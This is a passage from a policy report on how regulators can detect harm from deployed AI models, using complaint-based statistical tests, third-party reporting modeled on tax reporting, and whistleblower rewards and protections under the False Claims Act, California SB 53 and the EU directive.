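1. The analyst chooses the groups and finds each one's share of everyone exposed.
2. The analyst sets a threshold for how over-represented a group must be, such as 1.2 times its share.
3. Each new complaint raises or lowers every group's score.
4. A group that reaches a fixed score triggers an alarm.

One version of the score works like a bet. With a threshold of 1.2, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the over-85s make more than 24 per cent of complaints (1.2 × 20 per cent). For one bet size, the gambler's money grows by 38 per cent with each complaint from an over-85 and shrinks by 12 per cent with every other complaint. If the true share is exactly 24 per cent, the gambler breaks even on average (0.24 × 1.38 + 0.76 × 0.88 = 1), so a large gain is evidence that the share is higher.

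An analyst who tests 20 groups and accepts a 10 per cent chance of any false alarm would wait until the gambler has $200 (20 / 0.1) before raising an alarm about any group. If 63 of the first 180 complaints come from over-85s, the gambler has about $207, so the analyst raises an alarm about that group. In Dai and colleagues' version, the size of the bet changes as complaints come in.

That alarm would show greater harm only if the over-85s complain no more readily than average. If they complain 25 per cent more readily, the analyst would need a threshold of 1.5 to conclude that their rate of harm is at least 1.2 times the average. If they still made 35 per cent of the complaints, the test would then typically need around 900 complaints instead of 180.

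Dai and colleagues tried the method on real reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, divided into 29 groups by age and sex. At a threshold of 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk.

A second trial used real American mortgage applications from 2019 but simulated complaints. At a threshold of 1.2, the betting version needed between 403 and 638 complaints on average to flag a group. The first group it flagged had about 1.7 times the average rate of refusals despite healthy finances. But the simulation assumed that at least a tenth of refused applicants would complain, and in some versions that all of them would, which is very optimistic. In one simulation where people with weak finances complained most, a quicker version of the test also flagged groups with barely more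 harm than average.

The test depends on knowing who was exposed. For vaccines, this information came from a public survey of vaccination, and American mortgage lenders have to publish data on their applicants. Insurers and advertising platforms usually keep such figures private, so one that benefits from a model's failures can block the test. Regulators should therefore require deployers to publish how many decisions they make about each group.

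Even with those figures, the test cannot detect a model that harms every group equally. It may also miss harm to a group whose members rarely complain or don't know that a model harmed them.

False complaints could mislead it too. If people over 85 make 20 per cent of requests and 60 of 300 complaints, someone could raise their share of complaints to 35 per cent by filing 69 false ones in their name. Asking for a claim number and accepting only one complaint per decision would make this much harder.

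### What a second report changes

A routine report from a second party, unlike a complaint, does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. The best evidence on such reports comes from tax. American employers tell the Internal Revenue Service what they paid each worker, and the worker declares the same income. The employer has no reason to understate wages, since it deducts them from its own taxable profit. When householders pay a plumber directly, usually nobody else reports the plumber's income.

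*Tax Gap* (2024), from the US government's audit office, the GAO, gives the IRS's estimates for 2014 to 2016. Taxpayers misreported about 1 per cent of the income that third parties reported in detail, and about 55 per cent of the income with little or no such reporting.

Second reports don't explain the whole difference. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap* points out that the 1 per cent figure covers income such as wages, from which employers also withhold tax. An older IRS estimate helps separate the effect of reporting from that of withholding. It put misreporting at 4.5 per cent for income that a third party reported in detail but didn't withhold tax from, compared with 54 per cent for income with little or no reporting. Self-employed people also have more complicated accounts, so some of their errors are honest.

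The 55 per cent figure is also uncertain. It comes from audits of randomly chosen tax returns, which the IRS adjusts for income the auditors miss. The adjustment raised the estimated tax that sole proprietors failed to pay from $34 billion to $80 billion a year. Reducing the 55 per cent in the same proportion would leave about 23 per cent, still many times the rate for wages. The audits are also old, and even the IRS's projections for 2022 are based largely on them.

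A health regulator could copy the arrangement by having hospitals report every request they send to an insurer and the answer they receive. It could then match these reports against the insurer's. Hospitals lose money when an insurer refuses, so they have no reason to hide refusals. But while a tax office can calculate what a worker owes from the wages, a regulator could not tell from a list of refusals which ones were wrong, so experts would still have to judge a sample of the cases.

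The second party must not share the gain. A householder who gets a discount for paying a plumber in cash is unlikely to tell the tax office. A clinic and its software supplier may both profit from an overstated billing code, so their matching records would prove little. For some failures, such as an image that a user makes in a private chat, only the user and the company running the model have a record.

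### Who exposes corporate fraud

Employees can report what a company's own records conceal. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010). They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed the alleged fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's own managers or board.

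| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The federal securities regulator | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees came first even though most of them had more to lose than to gain. Of those who gave their names, 82 per cent said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Many others stayed anonymous, though Dyck and colleagues give their share as 45 per cent in one place and 37 per cent in another. Many employees said they would not report again.

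The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies more protection, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect. By contrast, auditors' share of the cases rose from 6 to 24 per cent after a new standard made them more responsible for finding fraud. Neither result is conclusive, because there were few years of data after either change.

Rewards seem to have worked better. In health care, where informers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for regulation and for the typical number of management layers in each industry. But the percentages imply that employees exposed only about nine of some 22 health care frauds, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

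The study also covers only frauds that came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) later estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate is based on former clients of Arthur Andersen, an audit firm whose collapse brought them extra scrutiny. In the earlier sample, employees exposed 27 of the 216 frauds. Combining the two results suggests, very roughly, that employees expose about 4 per cent of large corporate frauds (27 / 216 × 1/3).

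### How the False Claims Act pays informers

The rewards in health care come from the False Claims Act, a US law against knowingly making false claims for government money or knowingly failing to pay money owed to the government. An informer sues on the government's behalf, at first in secret. The government investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the informer can pursue the case alone. A company that loses can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and the informer typically receives 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers.

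The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 lawsuits that year. Cases started by whistleblowers produced more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments, and more than $5.7 billion of that total related to health care. In an older study of health care cases, three-quarters of the whistleblowers worked for the company they accused, according to Health Imaging's *Whistleblowers helped DoJ collect nearly $10B in healthcare fraud cases*.

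Rewards and legal protection together can make reporting worthwhile when neither would alone. Suppose a billing clerk finds that her clinic's AI tool has overcharged Medicare by $2 million. She believes she has an 80 per cent chance of losing her job if she reports it, which would cost her $400,000 over her career, so c, the cost of reporting, is $320,000. If the clinic had to repay three times the overcharge and she received 15 per cent, her reward would be $900,000. With a one in four chance of winning, that is worth $225,000 on average, which is less than c. If a law against retaliation would also recover half her losses, c falls to $160,000, which is less than the average reward.

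| | Expected reward | Expected cost | Does she report on financial grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $320,000 | No |
| Protection only | $0 | $160,000 | No |
| Reward only | $225,000 | $320,000 | No |
| Both | $225,000 | $160,000 | Yes |

The example leaves out conscience and the wait, which was five to ten years in some of Dyck and colleagues' cases. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) likewise recommends both rewards and protection, along with anonymous reporting, enough staff and funding, and advice for people deciding whether to come forward. Its cases all involve people who spoke up, so they are weaker evidence about what would persuade those who stay silent.

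Rewards might also encourage false accusations. Dyck and colleagues looked for this and found a lower share of frivolous lawsuits in health care than in other industries. Their measure covers only shareholder lawsuits, so it leaves out baseless tips that officials investigated and dropped. Informers who are paid a percentage of the money recovered get nothing if their claim fails, which should discourage the weakest claims.

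The Act's biggest limitation for AI failures is that the government has to be the one losing money.

| Failure | Who mainly loses | Could an informer earn a reward under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated Medicare billing codes | Government | Yes, if the company knows or recklessly ignores the error |
| Overstated income tax deductions | Government | No, but a separate IRS programme pays some informers |
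| Wrongful refusals by a Medicare Advantage insurer | Patients | Probably not, since the government pays a set amount per member |
| Rents raised with a pricing model | Tenants | Rarely, for example where the government pays the rent |
| Scam ads | People who click on them | No |

The knowledge requirement matters because a model can overcharge without anyone intending it to. A clerk who reports the error to her manager in writing makes it much harder for the clinic to say later that it did not know.

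The Act's reward system also faces a constitutional challenge. In September 2026 a federal appeals court set aside a Florida judge's decision that informers' lawsuits were unconstitutional, according to Littler's *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026). The court did not rule on other constitutional objections, and the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges*.

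Lawmakers could extend the idea by paying informers a share of any fine for harming customers or the public. A low maximum fine would then limit their reward.

### Which employees the law protects

Employees of companies that deploy a model are usually the first to see a failure that profits their employer. An insurer's claims analyst sees the refused claims, and a retailer's sales manager sees what the sales agent tells shoppers. California's SB 53 protects neither employee, because its whistleblower rules cover only employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job. Even those employees are protected only when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53.

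| Law | Whom it protects | Would it protect a claims analyst who reports wrongful refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Some safety staff at frontier developers | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees who report suspected breaches of the law | Yes, if the refusals appear to be illegal |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Yes, if the refusals breach the AI Act or another EU law on the directive's list |
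| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill from 2025 | Employees and contractors who report AI-related breaches of federal law or serious dangers | Probably, if the refusals break federal law or seriously endanger health |
| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents who try to stop false claims | Only if the government loses money |

The EU directive is broader than the AI-specific American rules because it covers consumer protection and competition law. A retailer's employee could use it to report an AI sales agent that deceives shoppers, and a landlord's employee could use it to report a pricing model that helps competitors raise rents together. The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true, even if they turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't require rewards. Most employers with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting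 channel, though workers can go straight to a public authority.

The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But most duties for high-risk systems take effect later, so an analyst who reports biased refusals before those duties start may need to rely on national law.

Whistleblower protection in the United States varies by law and by employer. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts whistleblower provisions in more than fifty federal laws besides the main one for government employees. Some of these laws only let workers sue over retaliation, while others also offer a reward. Bommasani and colleagues note that public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones, and that some of this protection may extend to employees of companies that sell AI to the government. A caseworker at a public welfare agency may therefore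 be safer reporting a faulty benefits model than an analyst at a private insurer with the same evidence.

Employees have the least protection when they report a model that harms people without clearly breaking a law. Under most of these laws, the employee must judge whether a rule applies, which can be difficult even for lawyers. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting anyone who honestly reports a model's serious errors to a regulator, whether or not the errors are illegal.

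### Confidentiality agreements

Employers can discourage reports with confidentiality agreements as well as dismissals. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of leading AI companies joined researchers in asking for a "right to warn" about the technology's dangers. SB 53 now prohibits frontier developers from using contracts to silence the safety staff it covers. The EU directive overrides confidentiality terms when a worker reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach.

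US trade secrets law also protects people who confidentially give a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. It does not give the same protection to someone who hands documents to a journalist, although the public may learn far more from documents like those Reuters obtained from Meta than from a confidential report. An employee should therefore get independent legal advice before copying anything.

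Companies have legitimate secrets, including patients' records and security flaws that criminals could exploit. A regulator can protect these by accepting reports through a secure channel and first asking only for a description of the evidence and where it is kept. An inspector should also read a deployer's standard employment and severance contracts. If these contracts forbid staff to contact regulators, or are unclear about whether they can, a lack of reports from employees is not reassuring.

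### Harm that nobody has counted

Some failures are spread so thinly that even employees miss them. Engineers at the company selling the tax assistant may know that customers like the results without knowing that the deductions are wrong. If nobody there has checked the model's answers against the law, employees have no error to report.

A regulator can change this by requiring deployers to have staff check a random sample of decisions and record the errors in each direction. The company might still hide the result, but several employees would know it and have a document to support them. The regulator should also require companies to give a reason whenever they end such a check, since ending it is the easiest way to keep every employee from learning the result.
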